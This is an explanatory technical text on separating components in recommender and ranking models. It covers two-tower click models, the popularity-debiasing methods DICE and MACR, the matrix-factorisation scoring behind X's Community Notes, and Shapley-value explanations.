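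Schnabel and colleagues applied the weights to biased matrix factorisation. They trained it on LaunchCast listeners' ratings of songs they had chosen and tested it on ratings of the random songs. Weighting reduced the RMSE from 1.38 to 0.99. In a smaller experiment, in which 290 people rated coats, weighting reduced the RMSE only from 1.10 to 1.05.

Better predictions for random songs don't show that each component improved. For LaunchCast, the estimated propensity depended only on the number of stars, and Schnabel and colleagues calculated it using some of the random ratings. The weights therefore gave the model information about how common low ratings really are. Much of the gain may have come from a lower global bias, which would reveal little about which users rate generously.

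### Two towers and one click

Many search and recommendation systems learn from clicks, which depend on where an item appears as well as on how good it is. Additive two-tower models try to separate the two influences. One neural network, the relevance tower, scores the item from its features, and another, the bias tower, scores its position on the page. Their sum predicts the click:

log-odds of a click = position effect + relevance

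Engineers train both towers together but use only the relevance tower to rank new results. Community Notes, X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system, also uses only one component to decide which notes to show. An error in dividing credit between the components therefore affects what people see, even if their sum predicts clicks perfectly.

Suppose a travel site always shows hotel M first and hotel N second. Users click M 50 per cent of the time and N 27 per cent, which correspond to log-odds of 0 and −1. By convention, the effect of the first position is zero.

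| Explanation | Effect of position 2 | Relevance of M | Relevance of N | Log-odds for M | Log-odds for N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only position matters | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Only relevance matters | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| N is better but badly placed | −2 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Adding any constant to N's relevance and subtracting it from the position effect leaves every predicted click unchanged. The relevance tower could therefore score either hotel higher, or both the same, however many clicks the site records. Swapping the hotels' positions for some visitors separates the two effects. If N gets clicks half the time in first place, its relevance is 0 and the whole difference comes from position.

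Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, work out when such a model has only one solution. They represent each position as a dot and connect two dots with a line if the same item has appeared in both positions for the same query. If the lines connect all the dots, directly or through other dots, only one constant for the whole model remains free. This constant doesn't affect the ranking, and setting the first position's effect to zero fixes it. Swaps between positions 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4 aren't enough, because nothing links the two pairs. Chen and colleagues had already proved the corresponding condition for models that multiply the two influences.

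The same item doesn't have to change places if the relevance tower scores items by their features. Similar items in different positions can connect those positions, provided that the tower gives similar items similar scores. Let L be the most that relevance can change per unit of distance between two items' features. Hager and colleagues show that the constants for two positions can then differ by at most

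2 × L × distance between the items

With L = 2 and a distance of 0.1, the uncertainty is at most 0.4 on the log-odds scale. It shrinks as the items become more alike.

This condition is harder to meet when there are many features, because close matches become rare, and when the model is a deep network, because its scores can change abruptly. Adding inputs to the bias tower also makes it harder. For example, five positions, three content types and two kinds of device make 30 combinations, and the data have to connect all of them.

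### When a good ranking spoils the training data

Earlier researchers had found that two-tower models performed worse when trained on clicks from sites with better existing rankings. One suspected cause was that good rankings place relevant items at the top, so position and relevance become correlated. Hager and colleagues prove that this correlation does no harm if the model is identifiable and can represent the true click probabilities exactly. The existing ranking then affects how often each case appears, but the same parameters fit every case.

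They tested this with simulated clicks on Bing search results, using a known position effect and up to a million training sessions. The simulated site normally used a strong fixed ranking but showed a random order in a chosen share of sessions. A model with a separate relevance parameter for each query and document failed to recover the true position effects when the order never changed, but recovered them at every level of randomisation tested. Models that used document features recovered them even without random orders.

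The model can credit position with the effect of a feature it leaves out. Suppose every page shows two hotels with identical recorded features, but one has better photos, which add 1 to the log-odds of a click. Position has no effect. The existing ranking puts the hotel with better photos first 90 per cent of the time, and the relevance tower has no data on photos. First place then gets clicks 71 per cent of the time and second place 52 per cent, so the model attributes a difference of 0.79 in log-odds to position. This happens even though the hotels sometimes swap places. If the order were random, the estimated position effect would be zero.

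Hager and colleagues simulated three such cases: a linear model fitted to non-linear relevance, a relevance tower without 36 of the 136 features used for ranking, and documents ranked by expert labels that the features couldn't fully predict. In each case the estimated position effects were wrong, and the error grew as the ranking became less random. The last case also explains much of the earlier finding, because researchers had often simulated good rankings by sorting documents by expert labels. When Hager and colleagues instead used a ranking learned from the features, the trained models were harmed much less.

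They recommend first fixing the model. Where that isn't possible, they weight each observation by the inverse of the probability that the existing ranking would show that item in that position. In the hotel example, the rare pages with the hotel with the better photos in second place then count nine times as much as the others, and the false position effect disappears. The relevance tower still can't distinguish the two hotels.

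In the simulations, the weights made the estimates nearly independent of the existing ranking whenever that ranking included some randomness. They didn't help when the order was fixed, and they didn't remove errors that the models would have made even with random rankings. Adding features can reduce those errors, but it also makes it harder to find similar items in different positions. Hager and colleagues therefore recommend collecting some randomised data and checking whether prediction errors vary with position.

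The label "position effect" is fairly well justified when a site swaps items at random, because the item stays the same while its position changes. The label also relies on the assumption that a given move adds the same amount to every item's log-odds. The simulated clicks followed this rule, so the experiments don't test it.

### Popularity, conformity and interest

Popularity poses a similar problem, but nobody can swap it between items as easily as a position. People may click a bestseller because it suits them or because others bought it. DICE, a method by Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling User Interest and Conformity for Recommendation with Causal Embedding*, gives every user and item two sets of latent factors and predicts

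click score = interest + conformity

Each term is a product of its own user and item factors, so conformity can vary from person to person. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the sum alone has infinitely many solutions. To narrow them down, they compare pairs of items and assume that the more popular item always has the higher conformity score:

- If a user clicks the more popular item of the pair, its total score must be higher, but the reason could be interest, conformity or both.
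- If a user clicks the less popular item, its total must be higher although its conformity score is lower, so its interest score must be higher.

*Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* (2023), a survey, states the general principle that an outcome one cause can't explain is more likely to come from the other. DICE applies this principle mainly to pairs with a large gap in popularity, where the assumption seems safest. A further penalty pushes the two sets of factors apart.

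Different splits can still satisfy the inequalities. Suppose a user clicks a little-known item with an interest score of 3 and a conformity score of 1, and ignores a popular one with scores of 1 and 2. Moving half of each conformity score into interest gives 3.5 and 0.5 for the clicked item and 2 and 1 for the other. The totals remain 4 and 3, and every inequality still holds. Only the form of the model and its training penalties narrow the choice further.

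The assumption about popularity can also fail. Some people avoid bestsellers, and some items are popular because they are good. A user who seems to have ignored the popular item may also never have been shown it. DICE would count the appeal of a widely loved film partly as conformity even if every viewer chose it without knowing what others thought.

A later method, MACR, by Wei, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Reasoning for Eliminating Popularity Bias in Recommender System*, multiplies its parts instead of adding them. It combines a match score with an item factor and a user factor, each between 0 and 1. At the ranking stage it subtracts a constant c times the last two, which is the same as computing

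final score = (match score − c) × item factor × user factor

The item factor is still in the formula, even though Wei and colleagues describe the subtraction as removing the direct effect of popularity. If two items both have a match score of 2 and their item factors are 0.9 and 0.5, then with c = 1 their scores are 0.9 and 0.5, and the popular item ranks first. With c = 3 the scores are −0.9 and −0.5, and the popular item ranks second. These scores leave out the user factor, which can't change the order for any one user. The value of c determines whether popularity helps or hurts, and engineers choose it by trial. On a news dataset, one version of MACR became more accurate as c rose to 29 and less accurate after that.

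MACR learns the item factor by predicting clicks from the item alone, so the factor captures anything that makes an item attractive to people in general, including its quality, much as an ordinary item bias does. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that quality and category also cause clicks, but say they ignore these causes. Calling the factor "popularity bias" assumes that general appeal should be removed.

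### What a rebalanced test can show

Both papers test their methods on data in which popular items count for less than usual. Zheng and colleagues kept only five-star ratings from MovieLens and Netflix and drew test ratings with probabilities that fell as a film's popularity rose. They measured recall, the share of a user's test items that appear among the top 20 recommendations. On MovieLens, recall was 12.9 per cent with plain matrix factorisation and 16.3 per cent with DICE. On Netflix, it was 11.2 per cent with plain matrix factorisation and 12.6 per cent with DICE.

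Such a test makes the number of ratings per film more equal. Zheng and colleagues say it resembles showing items at random, but every rating in it comes from someone who chose to watch and rate the film. If A and B rate only P and Q, and C and D rate only R and S, each film already has two ratings, so rebalancing changes nothing. A's predicted rating for R is still a star too high, and the test still can't detect the error. The LaunchCast survey avoided this problem because its listeners rated songs that were chosen for them.

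An experiment in the DICE paper shows that accuracy is only loosely connected to how well the components fit their labels. Zheng and colleagues removed the training task that teaches the conformity factors to follow popularity. The factors became less clearly ordered by popularity, but the recommendations got only slightly worse.

They also ranked items by each component alone. For lists of more than 40 items, the conformity lists overlapped by more than half with a list of the most popular items, while the interest lists barely overlapped with it. This confirms that DICE separated popular items from others, as its training required, but not that people clicked the popular ones out of conformity.

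Later work reached higher accuracy without a separate popularity component. In *Test-Time Embedding Normalization for Popularity Bias Mitigation*, Kim, Park and Kim (2023) found that popular items tend to have longer vectors of latent factors. They trained LightGCN, a recommender that computes factors from the network of users and items, then divided each item's vector by its length before ranking. They used MACR's data, whose test set is balanced across items, and tried both pairwise training, which compares a clicked item with one other item at a time, and softmax training, which compares it with many.

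| Method | Gowalla (places), recall | Yelp (businesses), recall | MovieLens 10M (films), recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGCN, pairwise training | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| LightGCN, softmax training | 7.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| MACR | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Normalised factors, pairwise training | 8.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Normalised factors, softmax training | 14.2% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Normalisation beat MACR only with softmax training, so part of the gain comes from the training objective. Still, a sum, a product and a change in vector length can all improve accuracy on rebalanced data, although they treat popularity differently. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Unbalanced Interactions* (2022) reports that the results of DICE and MACR vary between datasets, and suggests that both need careful tuning.

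Evidence from other recommenders also suggests that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model has separated its sources of variation. *Are Representation Disentanglement and Interpretability Linked in Recommendation Models?* found no consistent link between accuracy and separation in five models, not including DICE. Researchers had mostly judged separation from two-dimensional plots, and when the study tried to reproduce published separation scores, its scores were up to 78 per cent lower.

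One could test the conformity label directly by varying popularity cues, the way a swap varies position. For example, a shop that displays sales figures could hide them from a random half of its customers. If DICE's conformity scores measure how much people follow the crowd, the scores should predict which of those customers stop clicking on which bestsellers.

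## What happens when a platform acts on a single component?

In Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, contributors write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context. Other contributors rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful". A model predicts these ratings as a sum of components, but X decides which notes to publish largely by one of them, the note's item bias.

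The purpose is to find notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. X tells its users that a note will appear "if enough contributors from different points of view rate that note as helpful". Meta built the first version of its notes system on X's open-source algorithm, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025).

### A vote that corrects for viewpoint

The program began in 2021, when X was still Twitter, with a form of majority rule. A note counted as helpful if at least 84 per cent of its raters said so, in the version that Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, reconstruct. A large group of like-minded raters could therefore publish a note on its own. On 28 February 2022 the company replaced this rule with a model:

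predicted rating = global intercept + rater intercept + note intercept + rater factor × note factor

A rating of "Helpful" counts as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0. The model is biased matrix factorisation with a single latent factor. The rater intercept is a user bias, the note intercept is an item bias, and the product of the two factors is the match term. The model has no information about anyone's politics. It separates raters by how they judge the same notes, giving similar factors to those who agree. A film service would use the match term to find films that suit a particular user, whereas X uses it to set aside the approval that a shared viewpoint can explain.

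Suppose 90 raters belong to one camp, with a factor of +1, and 10 belong to another, with a factor of −1. The global and rater intercepts are zero, and we ignore the penalties for now.

| | "Helpful" in the large camp | "Helpful" in the small camp | "Helpful" overall | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note M | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note N | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |

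The majority rule publishes M and rejects N. Ranking by note intercept puts N first, because in this example each camp's average counts equally, regardless of the camp's size.

The penalties push the model further in the same direction. As Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, set it out, the fit minimises

sum over ratings of (rating − prediction)² + 0.15 × (squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (squared factors)

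The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors, so the model attributes as much as it can to viewpoint and only the remainder to the intercepts. This matters most when the ratings are consistent with both explanations. Suppose only raters with a factor of +1 have seen a note, and all of them rate it 0.6 above what their own intercepts predict. The note may be good, or it may just appeal to raters with that viewpoint. Any note intercept and note factor that add up to 0.6 fit equally well, and the pair with the smallest total penalty is an intercept of 0.1 and a factor of 0.5. Equal penalties would have given 0.3 for each. If the same number of raters with a factor of −1 then rate the note just as highly, only an intercept close to 0.6 fits.

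X refits its main model every hour, on about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*. To publish a note, that model requires

- a note intercept of at least 0.40
- a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5
- a minimum surplus of "Helpful" over "Not Helpful" ratings

Further filters deal with unreliable raters and the tags that raters attach to a note. A note that passes stays briefly in a preview state before it appears. Its status can change until X locks it two weeks after the note was written. About one note in ten gets published. X has also added scorers for particular topics and groups of users and, since late 2025, a "Gaussian" scorer that can publish notes with fewer ratings. Each of these represents viewpoint with a single factor.

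### How the number of ratings enters the score

The penalty also affects notes that both camps like. With the other parameters fixed, Laprevotte shows that

note intercept = mean residual × k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings. A residual here is a rating minus the global intercept, the rater intercept and the match term, so it is whatever the note itself has to account for. The penalty has the same effect as 8.97 extra ratings with a residual of zero. Koren and Bell's film biases worked the same way, with 25 in place of 8.97.

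A note with k ratings and a mean residual of 0.5 reaches an intercept of 0.40 only if 0.5 × k is at least 0.40 × (k + 8.97). This requires k ≥ 35.88, so the note needs at least 36 ratings.

| Mean residual | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.41 | 359 |
| 0.40 | No number is enough |

An intercept of 0.35 can therefore belong to a note with a mean residual of 0.5 and 21 ratings, or to one with a mean residual of 0.36 and 314 ratings. If both notes kept receiving similar ratings, only the first would eventually pass. The note intercept combines how much raters liked the note with how many people rated it, although researchers usually describe it as a measure of helpfulness.

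Laprevotte rebuilt X's main scorer to find out how many notes this affects. In the rebuilt version, 529,847 notes fell short of the 0.40 threshold but met every other condition. Of these, 178,783 (33.7 per cent) had a mean residual above 0.40 and fell short only because they had too few ratings. The rebuilt scorer only approximates the original. It passes 77.8 per cent of the notes that X's main scorer published, and X's scorer did not approve about a third of the notes that the rebuilt one passes.

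X gives these notes the status "Needs More Ratings", but many of them get no more. Laprevotte looked at the 152,749 that were at least 180 days old. Raters whose votes count added no ratings to 44.3 per cent of them after the first day, and none to 68.8 per cent after three days.

The requirement guards against notes whose high average from a few raters may be luck. Laprevotte's data allow a fairly direct test of which notes it keeps out. X sometimes shows notes to randomly chosen contributors, which avoids the bias that arises when people choose what to rate, much as the LaunchCast survey did for songs. Of these contributors' verdicts on the notes X had published, 90.8 per cent were "Helpful". When Laprevotte lowered the penalty on intercepts from 0.15 to 0.05, the rebuilt scorer added 36,671 notes, and 81.3 per cent of the random raters' verdicts on these were "Helpful". The penalty does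 hold back weaker notes, but most of the verdicts on them were still favourable.

Notes in small language communities are harder to publish because they get fewer ratings. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) find a median of 37 ratings per note overall but only 19 for notes in Greek script. By Laprevotte's formula, a note with 37 ratings needs a mean residual of 0.50, and one with 19 needs 0.59. X published 7.8 per cent of the Greek notes, against 10.9 per cent of all notes. When Andreou and Sirivianos reweighted the Greek notes to match the overall distribution of ratings per note, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7 per cent. That may overstate the effect of the number of ratings, because publication itself attracts ratings.

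### When a "Helpful" rating counts against a note

A note with 36 ratings and a mean residual of 0.5 has an intercept of 0.4003, just enough to pass. Suppose one more person rates it "Helpful". This rater is generous and shares the note's viewpoint, so the model predicts a rating of 0.7 even without the note's intercept. The residual is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is less than the current intercept, so the intercept falls to 0.3981 and the note no longer passes.

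An average can also fall after a favorable rating, as when a film with a mean of 4.5 stars receives a 4. But the film's rater could have given 5 stars, whereas this rater had already given the highest rating available. For a note with an intercept of 0.40, the model predicts a rating of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, although the scale stops at 1. Because the model adds its components without regard to the ends of the scale, even the highest rating from a generous, like-minded rater can fall below the prediction and count against the note.

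Refitting can produce the same result in another way. For a single note, the model in effect fits a straight line through the ratings, with rater factors on the horizontal axis. The note intercept is the line's height at zero. Suppose two raters with factors of 0.4 and 0.6 both rate a note at 0.7 after the model subtracts their intercepts. Without penalties, the line is flat and the note intercept is 0.7. A third rater, with a factor of 1, then rates it at 1. The line now slopes upwards, and its height at zero drops to 0.44. The model now attributes much of the approval to viewpoint, which is reasonable when all the support comes from one side.

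Laprevotte regards this as a defect in the publication rule and proposes a replacement under which support can never hurt a note. The new rule uses the model's estimates of each rater's generosity and side, but ignores the note intercept and the note factor. It publishes a note if, on each side, the note has at least as much support as, and no more opposition than, at least five notes that X published before, subject to some further safeguards. On 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, it recovered 75.4 per cent of X's publications and added 35,945 notes. Of random raters' verdicts on the added notes, 85.8 per cent were "Helpful", a higher share than for the notes added by lowering the penalty. For notes that both systems publish, the new rule was a median of 0.9 hours faster. The platform can therefore look for agreement between the sides without estimating a separate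 component for each note's quality, although it still relies on the model to identify each rater's side.

### A second kind of disagreement

With one factor, the model can correct for only one kind of disagreement. X uses a single factor to avoid overfitting and expects to add more as its data grow. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether the data already support a second factor. They fitted a two-factor model to 212.9 million ratings that 1.07 million raters gave to 2.33 million notes, from the data X had released by 14 June 2026.

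The number of factors was chosen by comparing errors on ratings held out of the fit. X had replaced the June data with a smaller release, so the full comparison uses 55.7 million ratings from July.

| Factors | RMSE on held-out ratings |
|---|---|
| 0 (intercepts only) | 0.3771 |
| 1 | 0.3085 |
| 2 | 0.2899 |
| 3 | 0.2892 |

The second factor reduces the error by 6 per cent, about a quarter of the first factor's reduction, and the third makes hardly any difference. The second factor's gain was at least 0.015 on each of five other random splits. It was 0.015 on the June data, which had been tested with up to two factors before the release disappeared.

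Another common measure of a factor's importance is its share of the variance, but the two measures disagree here. In the main fit, the first factor accounts for 57.4 per cent of the variance in the note factors and the second for 42.6 per cent, so the second looks almost as important as the first. Andreou and Sirivianos then shuffled the rating values at random among the existing pairs of raters and notes. The two factors no longer improved predictions, yet they split the variance 50/50. Random noise is spread evenly across directions, so each factor picks up about the same amount. With three factors fitted to the real July ratings, the shares were 36, 33 and 31 per cent, although the third factor was nearly useless for prediction. GAMMLI's importance ratios should be read with the same caution, since they also come from fitted values.

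A second factor that improves predictions might reflect a note's subject rather than its raters' outlook. To check this, Andreou and Sirivianos removed all notes on two topics, COVID/vaccines and Ukraine/Russia, and estimated the raters' factors from 45.9 million ratings on eight other topics. They then held those factors fixed, fitted the note parameters for each omitted topic on half of its ratings, and predicted the other half.

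| RMSE | Intercepts only | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 |

For both topics, the second factor improved predictions more than the first did. Shuffling its values among the raters removed the benefit and made predictions slightly worse than with one factor. How people rate notes about elections or scams therefore helps predict how they will rate notes about vaccines, beyond what the first factor captures.

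The meaning of the second factor is less clear. Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first factor as left against right and the second as trust in institutions, mainly because notes on COVID and Ukraine have the most extreme values on the second. They did not measure trust directly. The second factor from the transfer test also correlates weakly with both factors of the main fit, with an absolute value of about 0.26 in each case, so the test doesn't show that the factor they named is the one that transfers. The second factor may partly reflect raters' leniency, their region, or a curved relationship with the first factor.

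A note's position on the second factor is closely related to whether X publishes it. Andreou and Sirivianos took the fifth of notes that divide raters least on the first factor and kept those with at least 100 ratings. X published 71.5 per cent of the notes closest to neutral on the second factor and 11.7 per cent of those furthest from neutral. Without a minimum number of ratings, the figures were 45.8 and 2.7 per cent, but that gap is partly due to notes that divide people on the second factor attracting fewer ratings.

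Andreou and Sirivianos caution against attributing X's rejection of these notes to its model's lack of a second factor, because the notes have low intercepts with either one factor or two. Among politically undivisive notes, the average intercept in the one-factor model falls from 0.793 for the fifth most neutral on the second factor to 0.581 for the most divisive fifth. In the two-factor model, it falls from 0.801 to 0.563. If X added a second factor and kept its rule, it still wouldn't publish these notes. The limit on the note factor doesn't explain the rejections either, since the notes' factors in the one-factor model are smaller than average.

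These intercepts are on a different scale from X's threshold. Andreou and Sirivianos apply the penalty of 0.15 to a sum of squared errors, which has the same effect as adding 0.15 ratings with a residual of zero to each note. Laprevotte calculates the equivalent as 8.97 ratings, because the two papers describe X's code differently. In the refit, a note with 100 ratings keeps more than 99 per cent of its mean residual, so the penalty's effect on notes with few ratings can't explain the low values.

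The example of notes M and N suggests a simpler reason. A note that half of its raters find helpful and half do not averages 0.5, and adding a factor that separates the two halves doesn't make the note more popular. The one-factor model's mistake is to describe the note as mediocre to everyone, when people at one end of the second factor find it helpful.

A missing factor could also help a note. If nearly all of a note's raters came from the end of the second factor that liked it, a one-factor model could treat their approval as general and give the note a high intercept. The averages from the two fits are too close to suggest that this happens often, though they wouldn't necessarily reveal individual cases. With two factors, X would also have to decide whether bridging requires agreement across both divisions, which would be stricter than the present rule, or across either one, which would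 be looser.

### Ratings that respond to the rule

Unlike a hotel's position on a page, raters have opinions about the model and know that their ratings have consequences. In September 2022 the company introduced Rating Impact, a score that rises when a contributor's ratings agree with a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes.

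In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran the model week by week on ratings from before and after this change, using 1 October 2022 as the dividing date. The smaller of the two camps shrank from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent of raters, and the average size of its members' factors fell from 0.52 to 0.41. Contributors who had been active before the change moved more than those who joined after it. Among 1,202 people who rated in both periods, the correlation between the match term and their actual ratings dropped from 0.79 to 0.53. The model's mean squared error in predicting the following week's ratings rose from 0.093 to 0.163.

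They interpret this as conformity and offer a simple model in which contributors report a mix of their private opinion and the expected outcome. Suppose two camps with factors of +1 and −1 privately value a note at 1 and 0.2. Honest ratings give it an intercept of 0.6 and a factor of 0.4. If everyone expects the note to succeed and gives that expectation half the weight, the ratings become 1 and 0.6, and the intercept rises to 0.8. If everyone expects it to fail, the ratings become 0.5 and 0.1, and the intercept drops to 0.3. Before any shrinkage, the same private opinions can therefore produce an intercept that is twice the threshold or one that is below it. In both cases the factor falls to 0.2, which makes the note look less divisive.

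Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, more data doesn't remove the error caused by conformity. As the numbers of raters and notes grow, each note's estimated intercept approaches its true value if ratings are honest, but at least one settles on a wrong value if raters conform.

The evidence that people did conform is weaker than the proof of what would happen if they did. Twitter did not assign Rating Impact at random, and it began showing notes to all its US users that October, which could have changed who rated and what they rated. Bertani and colleagues also found factors moving towards the centre between March and September 2022, after the earlier change from majority rule to the bridging model. Most of that period came before Rating Impact existed, so some of the movement probably has another cause.

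Bertani and colleagues interpret their result more favourably, as a decline in polarisation. They compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors before and after the switch. Rater and note factors became less clearly divided into two groups, even among contributors active in both periods. The distributions of rater and note intercepts didn't change significantly. A network of who approved of whose notes, built without the model, also split less cleanly into two camps, although the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 per cent. They suggest that contributors may have been rating notes "Not Helpful" as an easy way to earn Rating Impact, but according to Alimohammadi and colleagues' dates, that incentive began only in the last month of the period.

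The two accounts give different reasons why the factors moved. A rater who has become more open-minded can leave the same ratings as one who has learned to guess the outcome, in which case both get the same factor. An influx of occasional raters can look similar, because the penalty pulls the factors of people with few ratings towards zero. Andreou and Sirivianos find two camps on the first factor among raters with at least 50 ratings, but not among raters as a whole. Ratings that affect what gets published can't separate these explanations. That would take other evidence, such as private ratings that don't count towards anyone's score.

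Publishing a note also changes the ratings that determine whether it stays published. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2 per cent later lost their helpful status. The number of new ratings rose by 39 per cent when X displayed a note. Contributors whose past ratings resembled those of the note's author became more supportive, and those whose ratings had usually differed became more critical. Both shifts were larger for notes that later lost their helpful status.

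When Chuai and colleagues reran the algorithm without the later ratings from the author's usual opponents, the scores of the vanished notes rose most. They conclude that many notes disappear because of polarised rating rather than poor quality. The rerun shows that the opponents' ratings lowered the scores, but removing critics' ratings would also raise the score of a bad note. Some critics may have seen a note only after it was displayed, in which case the earlier, higher intercept was less representative.

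Other researchers propose changing how much each rater counts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) adds a parameter for each rater's quality, because the existing model gives all raters equal influence on a note's estimated quality once it has accounted for ideology. Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings stay close to the model's predictions, whether or not they agree with the majority. This reduced the average error on the next week's ratings by 5.7 per cent. The weighting protects consistent dissenters only if the model can represent their dissent. A model with one factor would poorly predict the ratings of someone whose judgments depend on the second factor, so that person would lose influence.

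### Helpful to whom?

The global intercept plus the note intercept is the predicted rating from a rater of ordinary generosity whose factor is zero. So "helpful regardless of viewpoint" means helpful to someone at zero on the one viewpoint dimension the model has estimated. There may be few such people, and the ratings alone don't determine where zero is.

In the example of the two camps, subtracting 0.8 from every rater's factor puts the large camp at 0.2 and the small one at −1.8. M's intercept must then rise from 0.5 to 0.9 to keep its predictions the same, while N's stays at 0.8. M's intercept is now higher than N's and equal to M's plain average, so the correction for viewpoint has disappeared. Both versions make the same predictions, so the penalties determine which one is learned, and they have opposing effects. The penalty on rater factors is lower when the factors average zero across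 all raters, which moves the zero point towards the larger camp. The penalty on intercepts is lower in the original version, because M's intercept is smaller there. Alimohammadi and colleagues avoid the problem in their proof by assuming that the average rater factor is known.

Agreement across camps also differs from accuracy, though the two often go together. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of X's notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, but this is little evidence about the accurate notes that X never publishes. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta examined 60 notes on 29 posts that made the same claim about the election results and together had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes debunked the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results page. None of the 60 had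 reached "Helpful" status in the data she downloaded on 10 June.

In a case like this, an intercept below 0.40 could mean that the notes had too few ratings, divided people politically, or divided them in a way that the model can't represent. The number of ratings, the mean residual and the average rating from each camp would help distinguish these explanations, and anyone can approximate all three from the data X releases.

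## How does a built-in sum compare with explaining a standard recommender afterwards?

OMIC, GAMMLI and the Community Notes model learn named components during training. Most recommenders have no such components, but an engineer can train a recommender for accuracy alone and divide its predictions into contributions afterwards. The best-known methods for this post-hoc attribution are Shapley values and LIME.

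### Sharing a prediction between the user and the film

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the model's inputs and the winnings are the difference between the prediction and a baseline. A value function v gives the model's average output when only some of the inputs are known. The calculation adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes v. The change can depend on which inputs came earlier, so an input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders.

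In the four-by-four table, user A gives film P a rating of 5, and the user and the film are the only inputs. The best guess without either input is the table's average, 3. With only the user known, the best guess is A's average, 3.5, and with only the film known, it is P's average, also 3.5. If the user comes first, the user adds 0.5 and the film adds 1.5. If the film comes first, the film adds 0.5 and the user adds 1.5. Averaged over the two orders, each input adds 1.0, which is its Shapley value, and 3 + 1 + 1 = 5.

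The additive model has a user bias of 0.5, an item bias of 0.5 and a joint effect of 1.0. The joint effect is the sum of the community effect and the match term, and the Shapley calculation divides it equally between the user and the film.

| Rating | Prediction | User bias | Item bias | Joint effect | Shapley value of user | Shapley value of film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for P | 5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
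| A for Q | 3 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| A for R | 3.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| A for S | 2.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| B for Q | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | 0 | 0 |

A's user bias is the same for every film, but A's Shapley value varies from 0.25 to 1. The four values average 0.5, so they still reflect the user bias on average, mixed with A's tastes. B is a strict rater and Q is a weak film, but they suit each other well enough to cancel that out. Both Shapley values are therefore zero, which makes it look as if neither the user nor the film mattered.

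There are two common ways to average over unknown inputs. The interventional version fixes the known inputs and draws the others independently of them. The observational version draws the others from cases with the same known inputs. Suppose a model predicts 4 for comedies and 2 for dramas, and ignores the user's community. Comedies receive half of all ratings, but 80 per cent of those from community 1. For a comedy and a user from community 1, the interventional version gives the genre +1 and the community 0. The observational version gives the genre +0.7 and the community +0.3, because knowing the community helps to guess the genre and therefore the prediction, even though the model never uses the community.

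LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. This linear model is called a local surrogate, and its coefficients are the explanation.

Suppose a recommender adds one point to a film's score only if the user has watched both earlier parts of the trilogy. The best linear surrogate over the four possible histories, weighted equally, starts from −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each part watched. It therefore predicts 0.75 for a user who has seen both, when the recommender adds 1. Shapley values for the same user, with an empty history as the baseline, also give each part +0.5, but they start from 0 and add up to 1. Neither explanation shows that watching only one part adds nothing to the score.

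### When Shapley values reproduce the components

Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, work out exactly how Shapley values relate to additive models. They prove that every value function meeting a mild condition corresponds to one way of writing the model as a sum of main effects and interactions, and that every such sum corresponds to a value function. Choosing between the interventional and observational versions is therefore also a choice of how to split the model, much like choosing the weights in the functional ANOVA. Given the split, the Shapley value of an input is

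its main effect + ½ × each two-way interaction it takes part in + ⅓ × each three-way interaction + …

If the model has no interactions, only the main effect remains, so interventional Shapley values recover the model's components exactly, even when the inputs are correlated. Observational Shapley values recover them only when the inputs are independent, which is why they gave the unused community +0.3.

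Models with interactions need an explanation that also assigns values to groups of inputs. For A and P, the value of the pair is

v(both) − v(user) − v(film) + v(neither) = 5 − 3.5 − 3.5 + 3 = 1

Subtracting half of this from each Shapley value leaves 0.5 for the user and 0.5 for the film. These are the additive model's numbers, except that the community effect and match term are still combined. Bordt and von Luxburg call the general version n-Shapley values, where n is the size of the largest group of inputs that gets its own value. They prove that these values recover any additive model whose interactions involve at most n inputs, though the observational version is subject to the same condition as before.

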